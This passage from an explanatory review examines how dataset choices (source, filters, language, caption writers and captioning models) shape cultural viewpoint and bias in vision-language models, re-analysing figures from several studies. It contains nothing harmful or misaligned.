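They also tried all 20 combinations of three datasets out of six. The network scored above 80% on 16 of them. The other four were the combinations that included both DataComp and LAION, and there it scored between 62.8% and 72.1%. A classifier that always recognised the third dataset and guessed at random between DataComp and LAION would score 67%. DataComp and LAION were separate projects, but both took their pictures from Common Crawl and filtered them with CLIP. How recognisable a dataset was apparently depended more on its source and filter than on which team built it.

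Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tested which properties of a picture reveal the dataset it came from. They reduced the pictures to one property at a time and trained a new classifier on each version.

| What the classifier received | % correct |
|---|---|
| The original picture | 82.0 |
| Only the fine detail | 79.2 |
| The outlines of objects | 73.2 |
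| The distance of each point from the camera | 73.1 |
| A map of what kind of thing is where | 69.8 |
| A one-sentence description by a machine | 63.8 |
| The pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| A single average colour | 48.5 |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3 |

Every property helped to identify which dataset a picture came from, even the average colour, because the Flickr photos are darker than the others. The Flickr collection has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, which its users like to upload. DataComp has more products and graphics on plain backgrounds. It also has the fewest kinds of object per picture. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is because DataComp's builders, in 2023, kept pictures that resembled those in ImageNet, a 2009 dataset whose pictures tend to show one main object.

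Zeng and colleagues also trained a separate image generator on each of the three datasets. When the generated pictures were mixed together, a classifier identified which generator had made each one 77.6% of the time, nearly as often as it could match real pictures to their datasets. The generators had therefore reproduced features that make their training datasets recognisable.

### Why a recognisable dataset need not have a viewpoint

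The network partly recognises faint traces of resizing, which have nothing to do with what the pictures show. In *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), Saleknia and Sabokrou point out that the datasets store pictures at different sizes. Software resizes them all to 224 by 224 pixels before training, and enlarging a small picture leaves different traces from shrinking a large one.

To test whether networks use these traces, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. Three networks trained to identify which dataset an image came from assigned between 75% and 83% of the textures to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC12M, they assigned about half to CC12M. When trained only on the distortions left by resizing, with the picture itself subtracted, the networks scored 88% to 89%, slightly better than with real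 pictures.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure differences in content alone. They used DINOv2, a network that converts pictures into numbers reflecting what they show. A program sorted the pictures into three groups based on these numbers, without using dataset labels. Even with the best possible matching of groups to datasets, only 47% of the pictures were in the group matched to their own dataset. The researchers conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content.

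That figure is probably too low. A program that sorts pictures by their most obvious differences may separate beaches from kitchens, and so miss that one dataset has somewhat more beaches. The classifier that Zeng and colleagues trained on one-sentence descriptions scored 63.8%, and a sentence contains hardly any trace of resizing. So the datasets do differ in content, but less than a score of 84.7% suggests.

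Even a real difference in content may not come from anyone's viewpoint. DataComp has many product photos, but its builders could have collected them without preferring them, because shops post photos of what they sell. The picture sizes have even less to do with what anyone believes or prefers.

The game can also miss a viewpoint entirely, because it detects only how builders differ from one another. If every builder underrepresents Africa to the same degree, the shortage doesn't help a classifier tell the datasets apart. This is a practical problem because English-language web datasets draw on nearly the same list of countries. Finding a viewpoint that the builders share requires comparing their data with something outside it.

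### English-only or worldwide pictures

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained SigLIP, a model that works much like CLIP, on three versions of WebLI, Google's private collection of image-text pairs. The first version kept only pairs with English text, a filter that most builders use. The second kept pairs in all languages, and the third had those same pairs with the text machine-translated into English. Every model processed 10 billion pairs, and the team trained three models per version to see how much the results varied by chance.

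| Test | English only, % | Worldwide, original text, % | Worldwide, translated, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks around the world (GLDv2) | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Everyday objects (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the caption for a picture | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
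| COCO, finding the picture for a caption | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |

Training on the translated worldwide data raised scores on all four international tests and lowered them on the three standard ones, in each case by more than chance would explain. This is strong evidence for the third link, because dataset builders choose the language filter and the models were otherwise the same.

The effect is small for everyday things, though. Scores improved by 5.6 points on landmarks, but by only 1 to 1.5 on household items and everyday objects. Identifying a landmark depends on having seen that particular building. The English-only model labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal. Kettles in São Paulo and Montreal look more alike than the two churches do, so an English-only model is at less of a disadvantage in identifying them.

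The gains went mostly to the people for whom the English-only model was least accurate. Its accuracy on Dollar Street was 29.9% for the poorest group of homes and 62.4% for the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated worldwide data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points. Accuracy improved for South America and Africa but fell for North America and Europe.

A builder who looks only at ImageNet and COCO would conclude that the English filter improves the model. Both tests consist largely of Western pictures, so the filter raises scores on them even though it hurts the model elsewhere. An international test can also fail to reveal this harm. Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference between the models on English captions from Crossmodal-3600, a set of pictures from 36 language regions, but most of its pictures from non-Western countries looked as if tourists had taken them.

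Pouget and colleagues also tested whether builders have to choose between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on landmarks. Training on translated worldwide data and switching to English-only data for the last sixth of the training gave 70.3% on ImageNet, about the same as with English alone, and 45.9% on landmarks, two points higher. Mixing the two versions equally throughout gave 69.7% on ImageNet and 48.3% on landmarks. The equal mix therefore recovered most of the landmark accuracy lost to the filter while lowering ImageNet accuracy by less than one point.

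They argue that the order of the data matters, and that a model that starts with English-only data never fully catches up on the international tests. Their landmark results don't entirely support this. A model that switched from English-only to worldwide data for the last third of its training reached 49.2% on landmarks, about the same as one trained on worldwide data throughout. The data used last seems to have an outsized influence, so a builder who controls only the final stage of training can still change the model considerably.

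### A hundred billion pairs

A builder might hope to avoid the problem of selection by collecting everything. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, came close to testing this. Their team at Google DeepMind collected 100 billion image-text pairs, removed harmful pictures and personal information, and applied no filter for language or quality. They trained the same models on all the pairs, on a random tenth and on a random hundredth. Each model processed 100 billion examples in total, so the ones with less data saw the same pairs again and again. These are the error rates of the largest model:

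| Test | 1 billion pairs, % wrong | 10 billion, % wrong | 100 billion, % wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| COCO, finding the caption for a picture | 48.6 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Naming household items (Dollar Street) | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| Naming everyday objects (GeoDE) | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Naming landmarks (GLDv2) | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| Guessing where a photo was taken (Dollar Street) | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
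| Guessing the region of a photo (GeoDE) | 54.6 | 47.6 | 44.7 |

Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs made a significant difference on the international tests but not on the standard ones. The best explanation is that the larger collection contains more rare material. For example, pages in Telugu, a language of southern India, make up 0.036% of the collection, or 360,000 pairs in the smallest version and 36 million in the largest. A model trained on 10 billion pairs has already seen enough of common subjects such as golden retrievers, but more data can still teach it a lot about Telugu-speaking India.

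Most of the improvement, however, was in guessing where a photo was taken. The error rate for naming what the photo showed fell by only 0.1 to 1.3 points.

More data did not remove patterns found across the whole web. When Wang and colleagues gave the largest model a random ImageNet picture and the labels "Male" and "Female", it chose "Male" 85.0% of the time after training on 10 billion pairs and 86.6% after 100 billion. Its associations between men or women and particular jobs didn't weaken either. Wang and colleagues report that more data reduced the differences in accuracy between groups. The gap between GeoDE's regions shrank by about a point. The gap between income groups in Dollar Street fell from 33.0 to 32.1 points in the largest model but grew slightly in the middle-sized one. Pouget and colleagues had narrowed the income gap more by removing the English filter from a much smaller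 collection.

Wang and colleagues also directly tested the kind of filter that LAION used. They used CLIP to select 5 billion English pairs whose text matched the picture well, and compared models trained on these with models trained on 5 billion English pairs drawn at random. The models trained on CLIP's selection did better on the standard tests and worse on the international ones. Since both sets were in English and the same size, the selection must have caused the difference. A filter trained on Google's own multilingual data also made the international results worse. The builders wanted clean data and had not decided to drop those pictures for cultural reasons, but the filters gave lower scores to unfamiliar pairs.

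Dataset builders can also select data to improve results in rare languages. When the team raised each of seven rare languages to 1% of the training data, from less than 1% for all seven combined, results in those languages improved a lot and results in the common languages fell slightly.

Language modelling researchers call such losses on standard tests the "curse of multilinguality", meaning that a model that learns many languages does worse in English than one that learns only English. Chuang, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried to avoid this in *Meta CLIP 2*. They first had to find a way to select non-English pairs, because the existing methods for choosing a balanced set worked only for English. They then trained on 2.3 times as many pairs as their English-only model had used, so that adding other languages did not reduce the amount of training on English. Their largest model was 0.8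 points more accurate on ImageNet than its English-only counterpart, but a smaller one still lost accuracy.

Meta's gain on ImageNet suggests that worldwide pictures do not harm recognition of Western ones. Google's experiment fixed the total amount of training, so every picture from Tehran took the place of one from an English-language page. A company that can pay for more training and a larger model can add worldwide pictures without losing accuracy on Western ones. But because Meta increased the training as well as changing the data, its comparison doesn't prove that the non-English pairs caused the gain.

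### How text alone changes the reading of a picture

Builders of a vision-language model usually connect an image network to a language model already trained on an enormous amount of plain text. People who audit the pictures and captions never look at this text. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, tested whether it affects how the combined system interprets pictures.

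They measured Western bias as a ratio:

bias = score on Western examples / score on East Asian examples

A model that answers 60% of the Western questions and 40% of the East Asian questions correctly has a bias of 1.5, and a model that is equally accurate on both has a bias of 1.

The team used three tasks. In the simplest, the model names the object in a Dollar Street photo from a Western or an East Asian country. In another, it answers multiple-choice questions about photos, such as what food a picture shows. The last task uses WikiArt paintings that English and Chinese speakers have labeled with the emotion each work evokes. The team kept works on which at least three of a language's five annotators agreed, and separately examined those where one language group chose a positive emotion and the other a negative one. This task comes closest to measuring a viewpoint, because both groups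 judge the same pictures.

Ananthram and colleagues first tested six existing vision-language models, and the ratio was above 1 in nearly every test. Asking in Chinese lowered it in only 15 of 30 comparisons. Because these models differ in many ways, the team then built its own matched set by connecting the same CLIP image network to one of two language models, Meta's Llama 2 or Baichuan 2, from a Chinese company. Both have 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Llama 2's text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese, while Baichuan 2's was a balanced mix of the two. To connect the parts, the team used about 750,000 examples of pictures with text, either in English or machine-translated into Chinese.

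The ratios below compare English-speaking countries with China for the photos, and English with Chinese speakers for the paintings.

| Task | Language of the question | Bias with Llama 2 | Bias with Baichuan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | English | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| Naming objects | Chinese | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| Answering questions about photos | English | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Answering questions about photos | Chinese | 1.50 | 1.17 |
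| Emotions in paintings, all works | English | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| Emotions in paintings, all works | Chinese | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| Emotions, works the groups felt oppositely about | English | 3.45 | 2.71 |
| Emotions, works the groups felt oppositely about | Chinese | 2.47 | 1.23 |

The choice of language model made no significant difference for naming objects. It mattered for questions about photos when the team asked in Chinese, and it mattered most for the paintings. When asked in Chinese about all the paintings, the system with Baichuan 2 matched the Chinese speakers on 31.8% of works and the one with Llama 2 on 12.8%. Guessing among the eight emotions would score about 12.5%, so the system with Llama 2 did barely better than chance at predicting what Chinese speakers felt, even though Llama 2 could write fluent Chinese.

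The text a language model learned from can therefore change how a system describes a picture, even when its image network stays the same. The effect is absent when the system names a toothbrush and large when it describes the feeling a painting evokes, as one would expect if viewpoints are involved.

The evidence is weaker when the questions are in English. Ananthram and colleagues describe the reductions for paintings as significant, but the drop from 3.45 to 2.71 could be due to chance (they report p = 0.081). The drop from 2.20 to 1.98 is statistically significant but small, and corresponds to matching Chinese speakers on 14.7% of works instead of 13.3%.

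For the photo questions, the difference in the ratio between the two language models is more informative than the ratio itself. The questions for the United States and for China came from different datasets, and one may be easier than the other. Any such difference in difficulty would affect both language models in the same way, so it can't explain why Baichuan 2's ratio was lower.

To look for a cause inside the models, the team also converted the internal numbers at each layer into the nearest words while the models responded in Chinese to paintings. At the last layer, Llama 2's numbers corresponded to 51,387 English words and 135 Chinese words, while Baichuan 2's corresponded to 22,363 English words and 12,905 Chinese words. Llama 2 seems to work out its answer largely in English and translate it at the end.

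Adding Chinese at the later stage was no substitute for including it in the earlier one. When half of the examples that connect pictures to text were in Chinese, the ratios for photos did not change consistently. For paintings, the model's answers to English questions moved further from the Chinese speakers' answers, as if it had learned to keep the two perspectives separate.

Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 are closely matched, but they differ in more than language. Baichuan 2 has a vocabulary four times as large, and neither company has said much about its training text beyond the languages. Both companies also tuned their models on people's preferences, and Baichuan disclosed little about how. Some of the effect may come from those people's judgements rather than from the Chinese text. To separate the two, someone would have to train the same language model twice, once on mostly English text and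 once on mixed-language text, changing nothing else.

### Norman, a captioner that saw death everywhere

Norman, a captioning model presented in 2018 by Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab, is the best-known demonstration that data shapes captions, but one of the weakest as evidence. The researchers named it after the murderer in Hitchcock's *Psycho* and trained it on captions from a Reddit forum where people documented deaths. They then showed it inkblots like those in the Rorschach personality test. An ordinary captioner trained on COCO described one inkblot as birds on a branch, while Norman described it as a man being electrocuted.

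Norman illustrates how little a captioning model can describe beyond what its caption writers described. An inkblot shows neither birds nor an electrocution, so the COCO model's caption is no more correct than Norman's. Each model had to describe an unfamiliar image and did so with subjects from its training captions.

The team did not publish a paper with the model's design, the number of captions or the full set of outputs, so nobody can repeat the work or tell how typical the examples are. The team said on its website that, for ethical reasons, it had used no photos of people dying and had matched the forum's captions with randomly generated inkblots. If the matching was random, the inkblots could not have helped Norman predict the captions, and the model could only have learned which captions were common. It would then have written about death whatever image it was given, which is different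 from interpreting an ordinary street or kitchen more darkly.

Real datasets also don't come from a single forum. A more useful experiment would mix such captions into COCO at 1%, 5% and 20%, and count how often violence turns up in descriptions of ordinary photos.

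## How different people and models describe the same picture

A labeller who sees two boats on a river can often do little more than confirm the word "boat", while a caption writer must usually choose among details such as the colour of the boats, the town behind them and the people on the bank. Captions by different people for the same picture therefore reveal a viewpoint more directly than labels do, and are some of the best evidence on the first link, whether people with different viewpoints choose differently.

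### What psychologists found

Richard Nisbett, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and Takahiko Masuda proposed that Westerners concentrate on the central object in a scene and East Asians on the scene as a whole. In a 2001 experiment, Japanese and American viewers watched the same animated underwater scenes and then described them. According to The University Record's *East, West cultures may see things differently, says ISR researcher*, the Americans usually began with a large fish in the foreground, while the Japanese began with the setting, such as a lake or a pond. The Japanese viewers also made about 70% more statements about the background.

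The finding has held up in part. Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014) got a similar result with Canadian and Japanese participants, and suggested that the difference may appear mainly when people have to narrate what they see. But Hakim, Simons and colleagues (2017), in *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?*, called the evidence for differences in basic perception inconsistent, with many small samples and few replications. An eye-tracking study, *Does culture moderate the encoding and recognition of negative cues?*, found that Western Europeans looked more at the centre of a picture than at its background. East Asians did the same with neutral pictures, and divided their attention evenly only when the picture was distressing. Two days later, the groups did not differ in whether they remembered the centre or the background better.

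A multi-site study summarised by the University of the Philippines also challenges the broader theory that Westerners think analytically and East Asians holistically. It did not find the expected difference, and the Filipino participants performed much like the Slovaks.

A captioning model learns from the sentence a person writes, so a background that the writer noticed but left out has no effect on the model. It therefore matters little for captioning whether people see different things in a picture or only mention different things.

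### Seven languages and one set of pictures

In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences in captions written to train and test models. They used the English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean captions from Crossmodal-3600, the Google picture set that Pouget and colleagues found to be full of tourist photos.

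According to *Crossmodal-3600* (Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues, 2022), the people who wrote these captions all read English well. They worked from the same English instructions, which asked them to imagine describing the picture to a friend with a visual impairment. They first rated machine-written English captions for a batch of 15 pictures, then saw the pictures again without those captions and wrote their own in the target language. Rating the examples taught everyone the same style, and the builders hoped that after 15 pictures people would forget the exact wording. This seems to have worked in at least some cases. For one photo of a car museum, the Spanish caption mentions a car's number, 42, and the Thai caption calls the cars convertibles, although neither detail appears in the English captions.

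Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 translate all the captions into English to analyse them with the same software. They then used a language model to turn each caption into a scene graph, which lists the objects mentioned, their attributes and the relations between them. To combine several captions of one picture, they merged the graphs, counting repeated or similarly named items only once.

One picture from a smaller study by the same team shows how the count works. Three Americans described it as two very small boats on a river, toy boats in the water, and a yellow boat and a red boat that look like models. Three Japanese writers mentioned two boats with a building behind them, a model boat with people on the waterfront, and two boats on a river with a model town in the distance. If "river" and "water" count as one object, and "toy" and "model" as one attribute, a count by hand gives:

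| Captions combined | Objects | Attributes of the boats |
|---|---|---|
| Three American | 2 (boat, river) | 4 (small, toy, yellow, red) |
| Three Japanese | 6 (boat, river, building, people, waterfront, town) | 1 (toy) |
| First American, first two Japanese | 5 (boat, river, building, people, waterfront) | 2 (small, toy) |

The mixed set has more objects than the American one but fewer than the Japanese one. We can't tell from a comparison with English alone whether two languages complement each other or whether the writers in one of them mention more things.

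For the Crossmodal captions, Ye and colleagues found these averages per picture:

| Captions combined | Objects | Relations | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2.59 | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| Japanese only | 3.41 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| One language (average of seven) | 2.98 | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| English, French and Chinese | 3.71 | 2.41 | 2.36 |
| Three languages (average) | 4.35 | 2.94 | 2.97 |

The paper reports that mixing languages adds 46.0% more objects, 66.1% more relations and 66.8% more attributes. It presents these as the gains from adding French and Chinese to English, but they match the difference between the average three-language set and the average one-language set. Adding French and Chinese to English gives 43% more objects, 56% more relations and 86% more attributes.

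The gains are probably overstated, because the sets differ in size. Crossmodal-3600 has two English captions, two Russian captions and at most two Japanese captions for each picture. A set with one caption from each of the three languages therefore has more captions than a set in one language, and a third person will often mention something new, whatever language they write in.

The gains are smaller when the sets of captions being compared are the same size. Ye and colleagues had two models, LLaVA and Google's Vertex captioning service, write captions for the same pictures. With three captions in every set, mixing languages gave 21.9% more objects, 18.8% more relations and 20.1% more attributes. In the smaller study, 10 Americans and 10 Japanese people captioned 30 pictures. Combining English and Japanese captions gave 8.4% more objects, 7.7% more relations and 6.5% more attributes than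 combining English captions with other English ones. That study used few people and only two languages, but it is the paper's fairest comparison of human writers. Its gain in objects is less than a fifth of the headline figure.

The average difference is small, but individual captions can still differ strikingly. For one of the 30 pictures, an American described luggage "left unattended at a table", while all three Japanese captions that the team prints mention a man sitting or waiting with it.

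Ye and colleagues also report that captions in two different languages share, on average, only 63.1% of their objects and 39.5% of their relations. These percentages appear to describe a model's captions, not people's, because their table lists the same graph sizes as the results for Vertex. Two English speakers describing one picture won't mention all the same things either, and without knowing how much their descriptions overlap, we can't say how much of the mismatch comes from the language.

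### Whether a captioner picks up the difference

To test the third link, whether the mark reaches the output, Ye and colleagues tuned copies of a captioning model called GIT. Each copy learned from captions of the same 1,800 pictures, translated from one of the seven languages, and an eighth learned from an equal mixture. The team then compared the captions that each copy wrote for another 1,800 pictures with the human captions from every language. The score, SPICE, measures how many facts (objects, attributes and relations) two descriptions share:

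score = 2 × shared facts / (facts in the model's caption + facts in the human captions)

If the model's caption contains four facts, the human captions contain six, and two are the same, the score is 4/10, or 0.4.

| Language of the test captions | Tuned on that language | Best copy tuned on another language | Tuned on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.254 | 0.182 | 0.179 |
| German | 0.153 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
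| French | 0.181 | 0.152 | 0.153 |
| Russian | 0.159 | 0.143 | 0.145 |
| Chinese | 0.124 | 0.130 | 0.131 |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.146 | 0.149 |
| Korean | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.151 |

In six of the seven languages, the copy tuned on that language did best. The exception was Chinese, where the copies tuned on French, on Russian and on the mixture all beat the one tuned on Chinese. The advantage was large for English and small for Japanese and Korean, where another round of tuning might change the order. When the team repeated the test with captions written by Vertex, the copy tuned on the matching language did best in all seven languages. The results for LLaVA are identical to those for Vertex wherever they overlap, presumably by mistake, so they add no independent support.

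This is good evidence that a captioner learns what its caption writers tend to mention, since the pictures and the model stayed the same. It is less clear whether those tendencies reflect a culture or a few individuals. Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, warn that only two people wrote the Crossmodal captions in each language, which would mean that the "German" copy of GIT learned the habits of two people. Thapliyal and colleagues say that two different people captioned each picture, so the pool may have been larger, but they don't give its size.

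### Culture, grammar, translation or the shared examples

The shared examples are the easiest explanation to rule out, because all the writers rated the same English captions first, which should have made their own captions more alike. Requiring the writers to read English well should have had the same effect, since people who speak only Korean may describe pictures less like Americans than bilingual Koreans do. Both would make the comparison understate the differences.

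Translation errors could exaggerate the differences between captions in different languages. Ye and colleagues had native speakers rate the translations, which scored 4.68 out of 5 on average. The raters judged that the translations preserved 98.4% of the important information. For objects, the rate was lowest in Korean, at 90%. But the check covered only captions generated by LLaVA or Vertex, and people's captions may be more idiomatic and harder to translate.

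Ye and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict a translated caption's original language. It was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. They take this as a sign that translation left few traces in the text. But the classifier could also use the captions' content, and that barely helped either. A single caption therefore reveals very little about its writer's language, perhaps because captions depend far more on what is in the picture. Any differences between languages show up only across many captions.

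Grammar is harder to separate from culture. Ye and colleagues point out that a Russian speaker has to specify more about a movement than an English speaker, who can just say "go". *do asians really think differently from* (2010) applies a similar argument to Nisbett and Masuda's results. In its experiments, Japanese speakers gave more context before the main point than English or Chinese speakers did, and mentioned more background details overall. The researchers attribute this to how Japanese speakers organise what they say. A general East Asian way of seeing would probably affect the Chinese speakers too.

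Berger and Ponti compared captions in 31 of the languages in Crossmodal-3600. They recorded which of 25 kinds of thing, such as animals, buildings and sky, were visible in each picture, then measured how often captions in each language mentioned them. Captions in every language often mentioned people, animals and food, but rarely bags or jewellery. Languages differed most in how often their captions mentioned sky, plants and mountains, which fits the psychologists' interest in backgrounds.

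Descriptions in languages spoken near each other tended to mention the same things, but the correlation with proximity was only 0.34, and the correlation with family relationship was 0.26. The squared correlations imply that distance accounts for about 12% of the variation and family relationship for about 7%. Berger and Ponti found no correlation with a third measure, but it compares the sounds of languages, so it doesn't test the effect of grammar. Much of the remaining variation could come from the individual writers.

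A comparison of English and Japanese captions used COCO, a set of roughly 120,000 pictures, to reduce the influence of individuals. Each picture has about five English captions, and a Japanese project called STAIR later had about 2,100 people write five Japanese captions for each picture. Japanese captions mentioned clothing 2.09 times as often as English ones, body parts 1.51 times and mountains 1.42 times. English captions mentioned buildings 1.42 times as often as Japanese ones, furniture 1.39 times and bodies of water 1.27 times.

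This comparison is the best evidence for a difference between large groups of writers, because no individual could affect it much. It also suggests how much individuals can distort a small dataset. In Crossmodal-3600, both patterns were in the same direction but much stronger, with ratios of 3.78 for clothing and 3.52 for body parts. Different pictures may explain some of that.

The COCO results don't fit the rule that Japanese people describe the background and Americans the main object, since buildings and water are usually in the background. The instructions also differed. COCO's writers had to leave out unimportant details, while STAIR's had to describe only what was visible and avoid emotions and opinions. Some of the apparent cultural difference could therefore come from the instructions the builders chose.

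### Native and translated captions

Builders who want a captioning or search system in German often translate English captions, because that costs less than hiring German writers. In *Quantifying the Gaps Between Translation and Native Perception*, Buettner and Kovashka (2024) measured what translation loses. They tuned a multilingual version of CLIP on 9,666 pictures with different sets of captions, then tested how well it matched pictures with captions German speakers wrote. They scored it by mean recall, the percentage of searches that put the right answer in the top one, five or ten results, averaged over the three cut-offs and over both picture-to-caption and caption-to-picture searches.

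| Captions used for tuning | Mean recall |
|---|---|
| None | 24.5 |
| English | 26.9 |
| English, translated into German by a machine | 33.4 |
| English, translated into German by professionals | 36.8 |
| Written in German by German speakers | 38.4 |

Models tuned on native German captions scored 5.0 points higher than models tuned on machine translations from English. Professional translation recovered 3.4 of those points, so about two-thirds of the gap came from translation quality. Buettner and Kovashka attribute the other 1.6 points to differences in perception between English and German speakers. That figure is probably an upper limit, because the professional translators never saw the pictures and had to guess at anything ambiguous in the English. The native captions for tuning and testing also came from the same group of 185 writers, who may share habits that most Germans lack.

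English caption writers mentioned shirts 112% more often than German writers and trousers 143% more often, while German writers mentioned tables 37% more often. So English writers mention clothing more than German writers but less than Japanese writers, which is hard to explain with a simple contrast between East and West. German writers also tended to describe people more specifically, for example as "workers" or "athletes".

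Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025), in *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, tried to make captions more like those of native German and Japanese speakers without hiring writers for every picture. For each English caption, their program finds the most similar picture in a small reference set captioned in both English and either German or Japanese. A vision-language model rewrites the original caption to reflect the differences between the two reference captions, and translation software translates the result. In one example, the English reference caption described a person riding a snowboard down a hill, and the Japanese one also mentioned the person's blue clothing. The model then added a red hat to the caption for a picture of a skier.

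These rewrites raised mean recall by up to 2.7 points, and by up to 3.5 when combined with more general paraphrases. But they beat the general paraphrases by at most 1.2 points, so much of the benefit seems to come from having more varied captions of any kind. The method also uses one person's caption as a guide to how speakers of a language describe pictures. If the writer of the snowboarding caption happened to like mentioning clothes, the model would have copied a personal habit into other captions as if it were typical of Japanese speakers.

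### Captions written by models

More and more training captions come from models. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, report that most image generators since 2023 have learned from such captions. For their main experiments, they combined 12 public datasets containing 168 million pictures in total. One model from the Chinese company Alibaba described every picture, following the instruction "Describe the image in detail using one paragraph." When the team trained generators on captions from five models, the choice of captioner substantially affected how well the generators followed prompts. All five captioners came from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the test doesn't show how much would change with a captioner from another company.

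Developers of recognition models use the same method. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta model trained on billions of Facebook and Instagram posts. The team kept only posts in English and added captions written by an in-house model, itself trained on Facebook and Instagram videos. The new captions improved search but worsened video classification. The team suspected repetitive phrasing, which they found in about 3% of the video captions, and had a language model rewrite the captions more vividly. This removed the repetition, but the language model worked only from the text, so it could not restore anything the first model had left out.

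A captioning model of this kind writes a far larger share of the captions than any person could. COCO's instructions left thousands of writers to decide what was important, but here one model's habits determine that for every picture. Those habits come partly from training on text without images, as Ananthram and colleagues showed with paintings.

### Museum objects, described and redrawn

In *Polytropos* (November 2026), Jiang, Wang and colleagues tested what models' descriptions preserve. They had five vision-language models describe photos of 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and the Getty Museum in California. For 230 of the objects, they also had descriptions by the museums' curators. An image generator then drew a new picture from each description alone. Using only the new picture, another model named the culture the object came from, and a separate model judged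 whether that answer agreed with the museum's record.

The recogniser named the recorded culture for 52.1% of the original photographs and for 54.6% to 59.1% of the redrawn pictures, depending on which model had written the description. A redrawn picture can be easier to recognise than the original if the generator adds features typical of the culture. For example, suppose a museum has a plain Chinese bowl. If the description calls it a Chinese bowl and the generator draws a blue and white one with a dragon, the recogniser will probably identify the drawing more easily than the photograph, even though the drawing doesn't look like the original bowl.

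For the 230 objects that curators had also described, the table shows how often a correct answer for the photo stayed correct ("kept") or became wrong ("lost"), and how often a wrong answer became correct ("gained").

| Who wrote the description | Kept, % | Lost, % | Gained, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 41.3 | 11.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 43.9 | 9.1 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42.6 | 10.4 | 15.2 |
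| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 43.5 | 9.6 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0 | 10.0 | 11.3 |
| Museum curators | 41.3 | 11.7 | 10.9 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models push objects towards what is typical of their culture more than curators do. The table supports this for two of the models. GPT-4.1 mini gained 10 more objects than the curators did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 8 more. The other three are within one object of the curators. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are also the only models whose improvement over the photographs is clearly larger than chance on the full set of 374.

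The second conclusion, that the descriptions lose the particular object, has weak support because the recogniser used to test it could rarely identify an object even from its photograph. When Jiang and colleagues asked the recogniser which specific object a picture showed, it gave an identity for 9 of 1,821 redrawn pictures (0.49%) and 10 of 374 photographs (2.67%). The museum catalogues confirmed only one of the identities for the redrawn pictures and three for the photographs.

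Another test had a language model read the text of each description and guess which object it described. The model named a specific object for 32.6% of the curators' descriptions, compared with 7.8% to 13.0% of the models' descriptions of the same objects. The catalogue confirmed the named object for only 9.6% of the curators' descriptions. For the models, the confirmed share over all 374 objects was between 5.3% and 7.8%, so the curators' advantage is much smaller than the first figures suggest.

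A few of the descriptions give clearer evidence because readers can check them against the objects. One says a figure in a Chinese wall painting faces forwards, although viewers thought its back was turned. Another describes yellow lettering on a Japanese print as gold. A third describes a set of Chinese stone panels as ink paintings on stone in the tradition of scholar-artists, although the museum's account says the patterns are natural. Each description fits the culture but gets the object wrong. Jiang and colleagues present only seven such cases, too few to show how common the problem is.

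### Objects from the Americas

The recogniser was least accurate on objects from the Americas. It identified the recorded culture for 25.0% of the photographs and 32.8% of the redrawn pictures, compared with 80.0% and 86.4% for objects from East Asia. Jiang and colleagues write that the models interpret work from the Americas in terms of European styles.

The museums' records give another possible reason. They list 99 of the 100 objects simply as "American" and the other as "Mexican". A silver teapot made in Boston in a style copied from London may look English to a specialist too, and the test would count that answer as wrong. In one of the team's examples, two descriptions call an object American, yet the recogniser identified one of the redrawn pictures as European Rococo. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such an answer can be a reasonable judgement of style. To find out whether the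 models undervalue American traditions, someone would have to separate objects in European styles from those that look distinctively American.

### What the chain of models leaves uncertain

A wrong answer could come from the describer, the generator, the recogniser or the judge. The photographs and the curators' descriptions help narrow down the source, because they go through the same recogniser and judge. But Jiang and colleagues generated only one picture from each description. The answers for between 16% and 21% of the objects changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right after redrawing, and some would probably change again if the generator drew the same description a second time.

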